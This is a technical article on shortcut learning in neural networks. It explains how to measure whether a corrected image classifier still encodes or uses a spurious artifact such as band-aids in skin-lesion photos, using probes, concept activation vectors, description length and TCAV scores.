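# Residual encoding and residual use of an artifact after a neural network is corrected

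## Shortcuts, corrections and directions inside a network

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to base its predictions on artifacts, which are features of the data that are irrelevant to the task but correlate with the label during training. Examples include a ruler beside a skin lesion or a timestamp printed on a scan. A decision rule that relies on an artifact is called a shortcut, and it fails when the artifact appears with a different label. Many methods exist for correcting a network that has learned a shortcut. The obvious test of a correction is whether predictions improve, but even if they do, the network's internal features may still carry information about the artifact (residual encoding), and that information may still affect the output (residual use).

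The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In models that take both images and text, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) traces malignancy predictions to the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

### Band-aids and benign lesions

Much of the research uses photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive of skin lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from it. Coloured elliptical patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues took the patches for colour calibration charts, while other authors call them band-aids. Nauta's team trained VGG16, a standard convolutional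 network, on these images and then pasted patches into malignant test images. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions the classifier detects, dropped from 0.886 to 0.191.

To correct the classifier, Nauta and colleagues replaced every patch in the training images with artificial skin and trained it again. The same pasting test now lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, a much smaller drop than before but still a large one. The remaining drop is puzzling because the new training images contained no patches from which to learn a shortcut. Filling the same regions with artificial skin instead of patches did not cause large drops, which suggests that the patches were not just hiding useful skin. Nauta and colleagues suspected that sensitivity fell because the patches were unlike anything in the retrained classifier's training data.

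*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder case, using a VGG-16 classifier and the ISIC 2019 dataset. The classifier was right on 80.1% of the original test images and on 71.5% of the same images with band-aids pasted in. Fine-tuning it with a penalty on its sensitivity to the band-aid pixels raised accuracy on the pasted images to 74.4% but lowered accuracy on the originals to 78.0%. The gap shrank from 8.6 points to 3.6. Some gap might remain even for a classifier that ignored band-aids entirely, because a pasted band-aid can cover part of a lesion.

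In both studies the predictions improved. What changed inside the network?

### Backbone and head

A network is a chain of layers, and one can cut the chain at any of them. Everything before the cut is the backbone, or feature extractor, which turns an image $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, one for each neuron at the cut. Everything after it is the head, which turns those numbers into a prediction:

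$$f(x) = \tilde f(\mathbf a(x)), \qquad \mathbf a(x) \in \mathbb R^m .$$

The vector $\mathbf a(x)$ is the representation of the image at that layer. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, so a natural place to cut is after the last convolutional layer.

Nauta and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and trained only the final classification layers, for both the original skin-cancer classifier and the retrained one. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned only the last dense layers. The backbone therefore computes exactly the same representation of any image before and after the correction, including any trace of the band-aid.

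### Why training produces shortcuts

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from that label. The formula does not distinguish core features, which bear on the label for the right reason (the shape or colouring of the lesion, say), from spurious features, which correlate with the label only because of how someone collected the data. In the images of Nauta and colleagues, every lesion pictured with a patch is benign, and these images make up 41% of the dataset. Minimising the average loss therefore favours the rule "a patch means benign".

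*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) counts as artifacts both watermarks, which have no medical meaning, and a dermatologist's skin markings, which have medical meaning but no causal effect on the diagnosis. Some artifacts occupy a definite region of the image, while others, such as a slight brightness shift from a different scanner, affect the whole image and can't be cropped out. An artifact can also be hard to separate from a core feature within the network. For example, the features that respond to a lesion's colour may also respond to skin tone.

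To see whether a classifier depends on a spurious correlation, researchers split the data by label and by attribute. Two labels and one attribute that is either present or absent make four groups. For the images of Nauta and colleagues the counts are:

| | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 |

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, and it can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, usually the background that matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst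 group.

The skin data contain no malignant lesions with a patch, the group that matters most to a patient. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) therefore reports accuracy for three groups (benign with a patch, benign without a patch, and malignant), and the worst-group accuracy across those three cannot show whether a network misses cancers that appear beside a patch. To test for this, researchers have to create the fourth group by pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions.

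### Directions in activation space

Group accuracies describe the output. To say anything about the artifact inside the network, one needs a way of locating it in the representation.

Each image is a point in the $m$-dimensional space of activations. A direction in that space is a vector $\mathbf h$ with one entry per neuron, and the product $\mathbf h^\top \mathbf a(x)$ measures how far along the direction an image lies. A network typically represents more concepts than it has neurons, so researchers commonly assume that a concept such as "band-aid" corresponds to a direction across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. No theorem guarantees that a given layer will separate band-aid images from the rest along a single direction.

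Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) to find such directions. One collects examples with the concept and examples without it, runs both sets through the network as far as the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, which stands at right angles to the boundary between the sets. The usual choice of classifier is a support vector machine. With concept labels $t_i = \pm 1$, it minimises

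$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i(\mathbf h^\top \mathbf a(x_i) + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf h\rVert ,$$

where the first term charges for images on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, and the second keeps the weights small.

However, a direction that separates images with a concept from those without it well can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first responding to band-aids and brightness, the second to brightness alone. Adding a band-aid to an image moves the activations along $(1, 0)$. The best way to detect a band-aid is to subtract the second neuron's activation from the first's, which cancels the brightness. This gives the weight vector $(1, -1)$, which is 45 degrees away from $(1, 0)$.

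Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore turned the regression round. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, they predict each neuron's activation from the label. The slopes of these regressions form the pattern-CAV:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[\mathbf a(x), t]}{\sigma_t^2} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_t^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\mathbf a(x_i) - \bar{\mathbf a}\bigr)(t_i - \bar t),$$

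where $\bar{\mathbf a}$ and $\bar t$ are the mean activation and mean label, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. If a share $p$ of the images has the concept and the labels are 0 and 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and the variance equals $p(1-p)$. The fraction reduces to the difference of the means. In the two-neuron example this gives $(1, 0)$, as it should, provided that images with band-aids are on average no brighter than images without. If they are brighter, the pattern-CAV absorbs some of the brightness too.

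To compare the two kinds of CAV, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without an artificial concept and took the difference in activations within each pair as the true direction. In VGG16, the pattern-CAV was closer to that direction at all 13 convolutional layers on three datasets, although the classifier's weight vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The choice of CAV also affects corrections that work along a direction. Fine-tuning a VGG16 model to ignore the band-aid reduced the share of the prediction that a standard attribution method traced to the band-aid region from 0.51 to 0.46 with a support-vector CAV, and to 0.31 with a pattern-CAV.

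Directions remain useful in newer systems that put a small classifier on top of a large, frozen encoder. In an experiment from *DDxBasis* (2026), a dot appeared in 90% of the melanoma training images and 5% of the others. The classifier lost 25.1 points on test images where the dot appeared on other classes instead. The shortcut was scattered across the encoder's own features but lay along a single axis of a new basis built from medical concepts, and removing that axis removed the shortcut.

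### Where a correction acts

A correction is any change to a trained network, or to its training, that aims to stop it relying on an artifact. Reviews often sort corrections by technique. In their 2025 review, Pahde and colleagues distinguish between changing the training data, fine-tuning with an extra loss term, and editing the model without further training. This order is sensible for comparing how much work corrections take, but what remains of the artifact in the network depends more on which part the correction can change.

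Some corrections act on the whole network, through the data or the loss. The simplest is to delete every image that contains the artifact and start again, but as Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out, this also throws away whatever useful features those images contained. One can instead paint the artifact out, or add it to images of the other classes until it no longer predicts anything. On the side of the loss, *Interpretations are useful* (2019) adds a penalty whenever the network gives importance to the coloured patches. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

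$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. With early stopping it brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. A later comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO at 91.4%, with an average of 93.5%. If every layer trains, methods of this kind can alter the backbone. They do not have to. The group DRO objective concerns losses alone, and a network that still represents the background but no longer acts on it satisfies the objective perfectly well.

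Other corrections act only on the head. The clearest example is last-layer retraining, which fits a new final linear layer on frozen features. The two skin-cancer corrections also act only on the head, although one looks like a change to the data and the other like a change to the loss. The same penalty can act on the whole network in one experiment and only on the head in another, depending on which weights the experimenter trains.

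A third approach leaves all the weights unchanged and edits the activations at inference. The projective variant of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), from Anders and colleagues, resets the component of the representation that lies along the artifact's CAV. The layers before the edit are unaffected, and only the later layers receive changed activations.

### Two questions

The first question about a corrected network is whether the artifact is still decodable. Decodability is how well a given kind of probe, a small classifier trained on frozen activations, can recover the artifact from the representation $\mathbf a(x)$. It depends on the backbone, the images and the kind of probe, but not on the head $\tilde f$.

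The second question is how much the network still uses the artifact, that is, how much the artifact's presence in $\mathbf a(x)$ affects the output $\tilde f(\mathbf a(x))$. Examining the backbone alone cannot answer this question.

Auditors have often treated evidence that a network encodes an artifact as evidence that the network uses it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how this misleads. The researchers trained a VGG-16 model on skin images without a certain artifact, an imitation of the view through a microscope lens, and then audited it on images that contained the artifact. The early layers encoded the artifact, as expected, since they process whatever is in the picture. The model could not have learned the artifact as a shortcut, yet the score that a linear probe gave the artifact rose as the researchers made it more common among the melanomas in their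 test images.

After the correction, the output of the 2023 band-aid classifier depends less on band-aids than it did before. Band-aids are still exactly as decodable at the last convolutional layer, because the correction changed only the head, which comes after that layer.

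## Measuring whether the artifact is still encoded

When a correction also changes the backbone, testing whether the artifact is still decodable requires training probes on both the old and new representations and comparing the results. The outcome depends on the layer, the family of probes, the images used to train and test them, and the baseline for comparison, so a claim that band-aids are "still decodable" is incomplete unless it specifies all four.

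The choice of layer alone can change whether a probe detects the artifact. In their 2025 review, Pahde and colleagues fitted CAVs for several artifacts at different layers of VGG16 and ResNet50, then tested how well each CAV ranked unseen images with the artifact above images without it. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, CAVs from layers near the head succeeded, but those from early layers failed. Preprocessing is also part of the probe's definition. Before fitting the CAVs, Pahde and colleagues reduced each channel to its largest activation anywhere in the image, which discarded information about position.

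### Information present and information within reach

It may seem odd that a late layer reveals a pacemaker when an early one does not, since the network computes the late layer from the early one. In terms of Shannon's mutual information, the late layer cannot contain more. The mutual information between a representation and an artifact label $t$ is the number of bits by which the representation reduces uncertainty about $t$, for an observer with unlimited computing power. It obeys the data-processing inequality,

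$$I(\mathbf a(x); t) \le I(x; t),$$

so no layer can hold more information about the artifact than the pixels do. A backbone that maps different images to different activations preserves all of it, corrected or not. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) nevertheless treated probing as an estimate of mutual information. For judging a correction that is a poor target, because a network could scramble the artifact beyond any practical use without changing the number.

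Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difficulty with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Their alternative, $\mathcal V$-information, limits the observer to a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of predictors. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

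$$H_{\mathcal V}(t \mid \mathbf a) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f[\mathbf a(x)](t)\bigr].$$

The usable information is the reduction relative to the best prediction without any input:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\mathbf a \to t) = H_{\mathcal V}(t \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(t \mid \mathbf a).$$

Suppose half of the images show a band-aid, so the uncertainty without any input is 1 bit per image. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the representation carries 0.7 bits of linearly usable information about band-aids. The family $\mathcal V$ must include predictors that ignore the input, so that $I_{\mathcal V}$ can't be negative. Linear classifiers meet this condition because their weights can be set to zero. For a yes-or-no artifact, enlarging a family that meets this condition can raise $I_{\mathcal V}$ but not lower it, and if $\mathcal V$ contains every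 possible function, $I_{\mathcal V}$ equals the mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. It does so with the pacemakers because the intermediate layers turn a pattern that a linear classifier cannot detect into one that it can. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary probing estimates $\mathcal V$-information when the probe is scored by its held-out log loss. The estimate tends to be low, because a probe trained on limited data does no better on average than the best member of its family.

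### Accuracy and memorisation

Instead of bits, most studies report a simpler measure, either held-out accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen image with the artifact a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on how common the artifact is. If 5% of images contain a ruler, a probe that always answers "no ruler" has an accuracy of 95%. Labelling errors affect both measures. Pahde and colleagues found that, among images without an artifact label, those with the highest CAV scores contained rulers or pacemakers that the annotators had missed. A test based on those labels would count these correct detections as mistakes.

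A probe can also score high because of its own capacity to learn. To measure that capacity, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech and also trained probes on a control task. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

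| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 points on the arbitrary one. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe, or at least a small one.

A high score on a control task, however, need not come from the probe alone, because the representation encodes which word it stands for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it learned very little by itself. Control tasks are also harder to apply to photographs, because photographs, unlike words, usually do not recur. If each image gets its own random label, every probe will score at chance on new images, however much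 it can memorise. A useful control needs something that recurs across images, such as the patient or the hospital.

### Description length

Another approach is to measure how much effort a probe needs to extract the artifact. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) treat probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the representations of $n$ images, but only Alice has the artifact labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels, the uniform code, which ignores the representations, takes $n\log_2 K$ bits.

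In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at images $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S = n$. She sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, and retrain. The total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}\bigl(t_i \mid \mathbf a(x_i)\bigr),$$

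where $\theta_j$ are the parameters of the probe trained on the first $n_j$ images. The compression ratio is the uniform length divided by the online length, so a higher ratio means a more accessible artifact.

Take 1,000 images, half of them with a band-aid, and two networks. The table gives the bits that Alice needs for each block.

| Images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100, uniform code | 100 | 100 |
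| 101–200 | 60 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 80 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 360 | 450 |
| Compression | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On the last block, the loss is 0.2 bits per image for both networks, so a conventional probe trained on 400 images would show no difference between them. Compression is higher for network A because its probe needs fewer examples to reach that loss.

Voita and Titov tested the measure on the random-tag task. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. The online code gave the opposite ranking, since it was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by code length never did. Description-length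 probing is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Compression relative to a uniform code can overstate how much of the artifact is encoded, because the uniform code assumes that all labels are equally common. If only 5% of images contain a ruler, a probe that ignores the image and always gives rulers a probability of 5% needs about 0.29 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for the uniform code. This is a compression of 3.5, even though the probe has decoded nothing from the image. The probing set should therefore contain equal numbers of images with and without the artifact, or compression should be measured against a code based on the artifact's frequency.

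The other pitfall is that results can depend on the size of the probing set. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ranking of two representations, by either accuracy or description length, can reverse between a small set and a large one. In its example, one representation is a noisy copy of the label, so a probe can use it right away but never predicts the label perfectly. The other is raw data from which a probe can work out the label exactly, but only with enough examples. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it. At the very least, the probes before and after a correction should train on the same number of images.

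### Untrained, pretrained and uncorrected networks

Suppose a linear probe detects band-aids in a corrected network with 90% accuracy. The correction may have failed, or any network with that architecture might give the same result. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed networks with random weights on images of coloured, textured shapes. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and from an untrained ResNet-50. On images of large letters made out of small ones, a linear probe on the untrained AlexNet identified letters of each size more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Training on one feature made the others less decodable than in the untrained network, but they remained decodable above chance. A brightly coloured band-aid is likely to be decodable from almost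 any network that receives the image, so chance is the wrong baseline for the probe's accuracy.

How well the artifact can be decoded from an untrained network of the same architecture depends only on the architecture and the images. Decodability from a pretrained network, before any training on the medical task, also includes the effect of general-purpose training. Decodability from the uncorrected network further includes the effect of training on the biased data, so only comparing the corrected network with the uncorrected one isolates the effect of the correction.

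Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared corrected networks with three baselines. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The artifact was that every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first. A linear probe compressed the artifact labels by a factor of 1.4 with random weights, 1.9 after pretraining and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. For the corrected networks, the factor was between 3.6 and 4.9, so the artifact had become easier to decode. Without the 3.2 for comparison, a reader might mistake these figures for a remnant that the corrections had failed to remove.

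One untrained network is a weak baseline because random weights vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a formal test: compute the same score on $B$ randomised networks, count the $k$ that do at least as well as the real one, and report $(k+1)/(B+1)$ as the p-value. With five untrained networks, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, and reaching 0.05 takes at least nineteen. Shuffling the labels takes less compute, but the resulting test can be far too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026), which probes networks trained to solve physical equations, found that every concept passed a shuffling test easily, because the concepts vary smoothly over space and shuffled labels do not. A band-aid would probably pass a shuffling test too, even in an untrained network.

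### Reading the diagnosis instead of the artifact

The most serious problem in interpreting a probe's score is label confounding, which arises from the same correlation that caused the shortcut. If the probing images have the same bias as the training images, the diagnosis predicts the artifact, so a probe can score well by detecting the diagnosis rather than the artifact.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of benign and malignant images, with band-aids on 90% of the benign ones and 10% of the malignant ones, and a representation encodes the diagnosis perfectly but the band-aid not at all. A probe that predicts a band-aid for every benign lesion and for no malignant one still has an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90, and it extracts 0.53 bits of usable information about the band-aid. How much this inflates the score depends on the data. In the images of Nauta and colleagues, all patches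 are on benign lesions but most benign lesions have none, so predicting a patch for every benign lesion gives an AUROC of only 0.60. Label confounding would also produce the pattern that Rane and colleagues observed, in which a probe's score for an artifact rose as the artifact became more common among melanomas.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on the diagnosis even when the representation encodes the artifact clearly. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the first coordinate of a representation encodes the band-aid and the second encodes the diagnosis. Images with a band-aid lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and images without one lie at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The first coordinate separates the two groups perfectly,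 with a margin of 1. The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ also separates them perfectly and has the largest possible margin, $\sqrt2$, so the probe chooses it. This direction weights the diagnosis as heavily as the band-aid because the two agree at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the examples nearest the boundary that uses the band-aid alone. The probe's accuracy on these images is still 100%, so the score does not reveal that the direction is wrong.

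The remedy is to break the correlation in the probing data. One way is to train and test a separate probe within each class, where the diagnosis is constant and can't help predict the artifact. Another is to use equal numbers of images from all four combinations of diagnosis and artifact, so that a probe relying only on the diagnosis scores 50%. Both the training and test images should be balanced, since a probe trained on biased images may learn the diagnosis and then underestimate how well the artifact is encoded when tested on balanced ones. Hermann and Lampinen trained and validated their probes for the networks described above on images with uncorrelated features. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their data by artifact but mixed the task labels; when they repeated the analysis for each label separately, the trends were the same.

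The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues offers a third route. They train one probe on a baseline variable alone and another on that variable together with the representation, then subtract. With the diagnosis $y$ as the baseline, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\mathbf a \to t \mid y) = H_{\mathcal V}(t \mid y) - H_{\mathcal V}(t \mid y, \mathbf a),$$

the usable information about the artifact beyond what the diagnosis already gives. A related control appears in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where the confounder is the position of a hidden state in a language model's chain of reasoning. A second probe trains on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so it can exploit position and nothing else. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263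 in the other. For skin images one would shuffle the band-aid labels among images with the same diagnosis.

These methods need examples of the artifact in each class. In the images Nauta and colleagues used, patches appear only in the benign class, so one can either probe within that class or paste patches into malignant images. Holding the diagnosis constant also leaves other correlations in place. For example, rulers might appear more often beside large lesions. Pairs of images that differ only in the artifact would remove these correlations too, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends such counterfactual data for probing generally. However, a pasted patch may be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

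### When a probe fails

If the probe scores no better than chance after all these precautions, then this family of probes, with this much data, could not recover the artifact at this layer, but the information may still be present. For example, suppose two neurons independently take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, and an image contains a band-aid exactly when the two values differ. A linear probe cannot achieve a lower average log loss than a constant guess, while a probe with one small hidden layer can bring the loss close to zero. The linearly usable information is zero, even though the mutual information between the neurons and the presence of a band-aid is one bit. Linear erasure methods guarantee only that the linearly usable information is zero.

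Real representations can behave similarly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a probe with a nonlinear kernel that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A null result is more convincing when larger probes fail too. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on data with an easy feature and a harder one, which depended on whether two inputs differed. When the easy feature was predictive enough, the networks suppressed the harder one. Probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples, then recovered the harder feature little better than linear probes did. The networks still retained some information, since a linear probe could recover a single input from an unpredictive feature about 80% of the time.

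The appropriate probe size depends partly on the network's head. VGG16's head has three fully connected layers, so it can compute functions that no linear probe can. The head may therefore be able to detect the band-aid from the last convolutional layer even if a linear probe fails to find it there.

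## Measuring whether the network still uses the artifact

Probes measure what some classifier could recover from a representation, whereas use depends on what the network's own head does with it. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the artifact's trace in image $x$, meaning the change in activations that the artifact causes. The use of the artifact on that image is the change in output when one adds the trace and holds everything else fixed:

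$$U(x) = \tilde f\bigl(\mathbf a(x) + \Delta(x)\bigr) - \tilde f\bigl(\mathbf a(x)\bigr).$$

The output here is a single number, usually the logit for one class, which the network then converts into a probability. Researchers rarely know $\Delta(x)$ exactly, so most measures of use replace it with a step along an estimated artifact direction, such as a CAV.

| Measure | What changes | What stays fixed | Needs the artifact direction? |
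|---|---|---|---|
| Directional sensitivity and TCAV score | A tiny step along the direction | Activations at right angles to it | Yes |
| Finite shift | A step of realistic size | Activations at right angles to it | Yes |
| Projection | The component along the direction becomes zero | Activations at right angles to it | Yes |
| Inserting the artifact | Part of the image | The rest of the image | No |
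| Relevance on the artifact region | Nothing | The image and the network | No, but it needs a mask of the region |

### Directional sensitivity

Directional sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the artifact direction $\mathbf h$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{\tilde f(\mathbf a(x)+\epsilon\mathbf h)-\tilde f(\mathbf a(x))}{\epsilon}.$$

For a small step, the output is approximately $\tilde f(\mathbf a(x)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\tilde f(\mathbf a(x))^\top\mathbf h$, with an error that shrinks faster than $\epsilon$. Subtracting the original output and dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves

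$$S(x) = \nabla\tilde f(\mathbf a(x))^\top\mathbf h = \sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial a_j}\,h_j .$$

If the head is linear, with $\tilde f(\mathbf a)=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf a+b$, the gradient is $\mathbf w$ everywhere and the sensitivity is $\mathbf w^\top\mathbf h$, the head's weight along the artifact direction. The sensitivity is therefore the same for every image, and a step of any length $\alpha$ along $\mathbf h$ changes the output by exactly $\alpha\,\mathbf w^\top\mathbf h$.

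The length of $\mathbf h$ matters when a correction changes the backbone. If the correction doubles every activation and halves the head's weights, no prediction changes, but the sensitivity along a CAV of length one falls by half, which an auditor could mistake for a successful correction. Not normalizing the pattern-CAV avoids this problem, because the pattern-CAV is a difference of mean activations and doubles along with them.

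### The TCAV score

To summarise sensitivity over many images, Kim and colleagues proposed the TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs"), the share of images in a set $X$ for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X : S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}.$$

Kim and colleagues take $X$ to be the images of one class. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the images that contain the artifact. A score near 1 means that moving along the direction nearly always raises the output, and a score near 0 means that doing so nearly always lowers the output. Researchers read a score of 0.5 as no consistent effect.

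Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on networks that classified photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. They varied how often the caption matched the picture, then removed the captions from test images to see how much each network depended on them. The TCAV scores closely tracked the results of this test.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity. With a linear head, it is almost always 0 or 1, even if the artifact has a negligible effect. If the artifact raises the logit by 3 on half of the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the score is 0.5, although the network uses the artifact on every image. In one correction that Dreyer and colleagues tested, the average size of the sensitivity fell by 78%, while the TCAV score fell only from 1.00 to 0.98.

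Dreyer and colleagues therefore also report the mean of $|S(x)|$. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the signed sensitivities instead, so opposite effects on different images cancel out. The mean absolute value is safer for checking a correction because it counts the artifact's effects in both directions.

A score far from 0.5 can also arise by chance, since even a random direction gives 0 or 1 when the head is linear. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried this test on concepts that should not matter, such as colour for the class "apron" and texture for "great white shark", and it gave a significant result every time. They replaced it with a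 permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels, fits new CAVs and measures how often these score as far from 0.5 as the real one. After correction for multiple testing, the permutation test found no significant effect for any of them. Pfau and colleagues chose the control concepts by intuition, so some small effects may have been real, but a test that always finds an effect cannot show that a correction worked.

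### When the direction is wrong

All the measures that need a direction can fail if the direction is wrong. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, band-aids move the activations along $(1,0)$, but the classifier that detects them best has the weight vector $(1,-1)$. The table compares the sensitivities of two linear heads along these two vectors.

| Head's weights | Along $(1,0)$ | Along $(1,-1)$ |
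|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | −1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 |

Only the second head uses band-aids, but the classifier's vector suggests that only the first does.

Pahde and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with a linear model that did not use the concept. Sensitivity along the pattern-CAV stayed at zero, but sensitivity along the classifier's weight vector varied with the orientation of an unrelated signal. They also trained networks on synthetic pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class, so the networks had to use that part. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-CAVs correctly gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible, while classifier-based CAVs understated the dependence. For ResNet18, both kinds succeeded.

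Pattern-CAVs are still vulnerable to label confounding. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, point out that the mean activation of images with an artifact is a weighted average over the classes. If $s=1$ marks images with the artifact, then

$$\boldsymbol\mu(s) = \sum_y P(y\mid s)\,\boldsymbol\mu(y,s).$$

In the earlier example, 90% of benign and 10% of malignant images have band-aids, and the representation does not encode the band-aids. The mean representation of images with band-aids minus the mean of those without is $0.8\,(\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{benign}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{malignant}})$. The supposed band-aid direction is therefore the diagnosis direction, and any useful head is sensitive to it.

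In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network learned to ignore colour, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers recoloured the bars. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, probably because of label confounding. One remedy is to fit the CAV within a single class, as Dreyer and colleagues do, so that the direction cannot reflect a difference between classes.

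### Finite shifts

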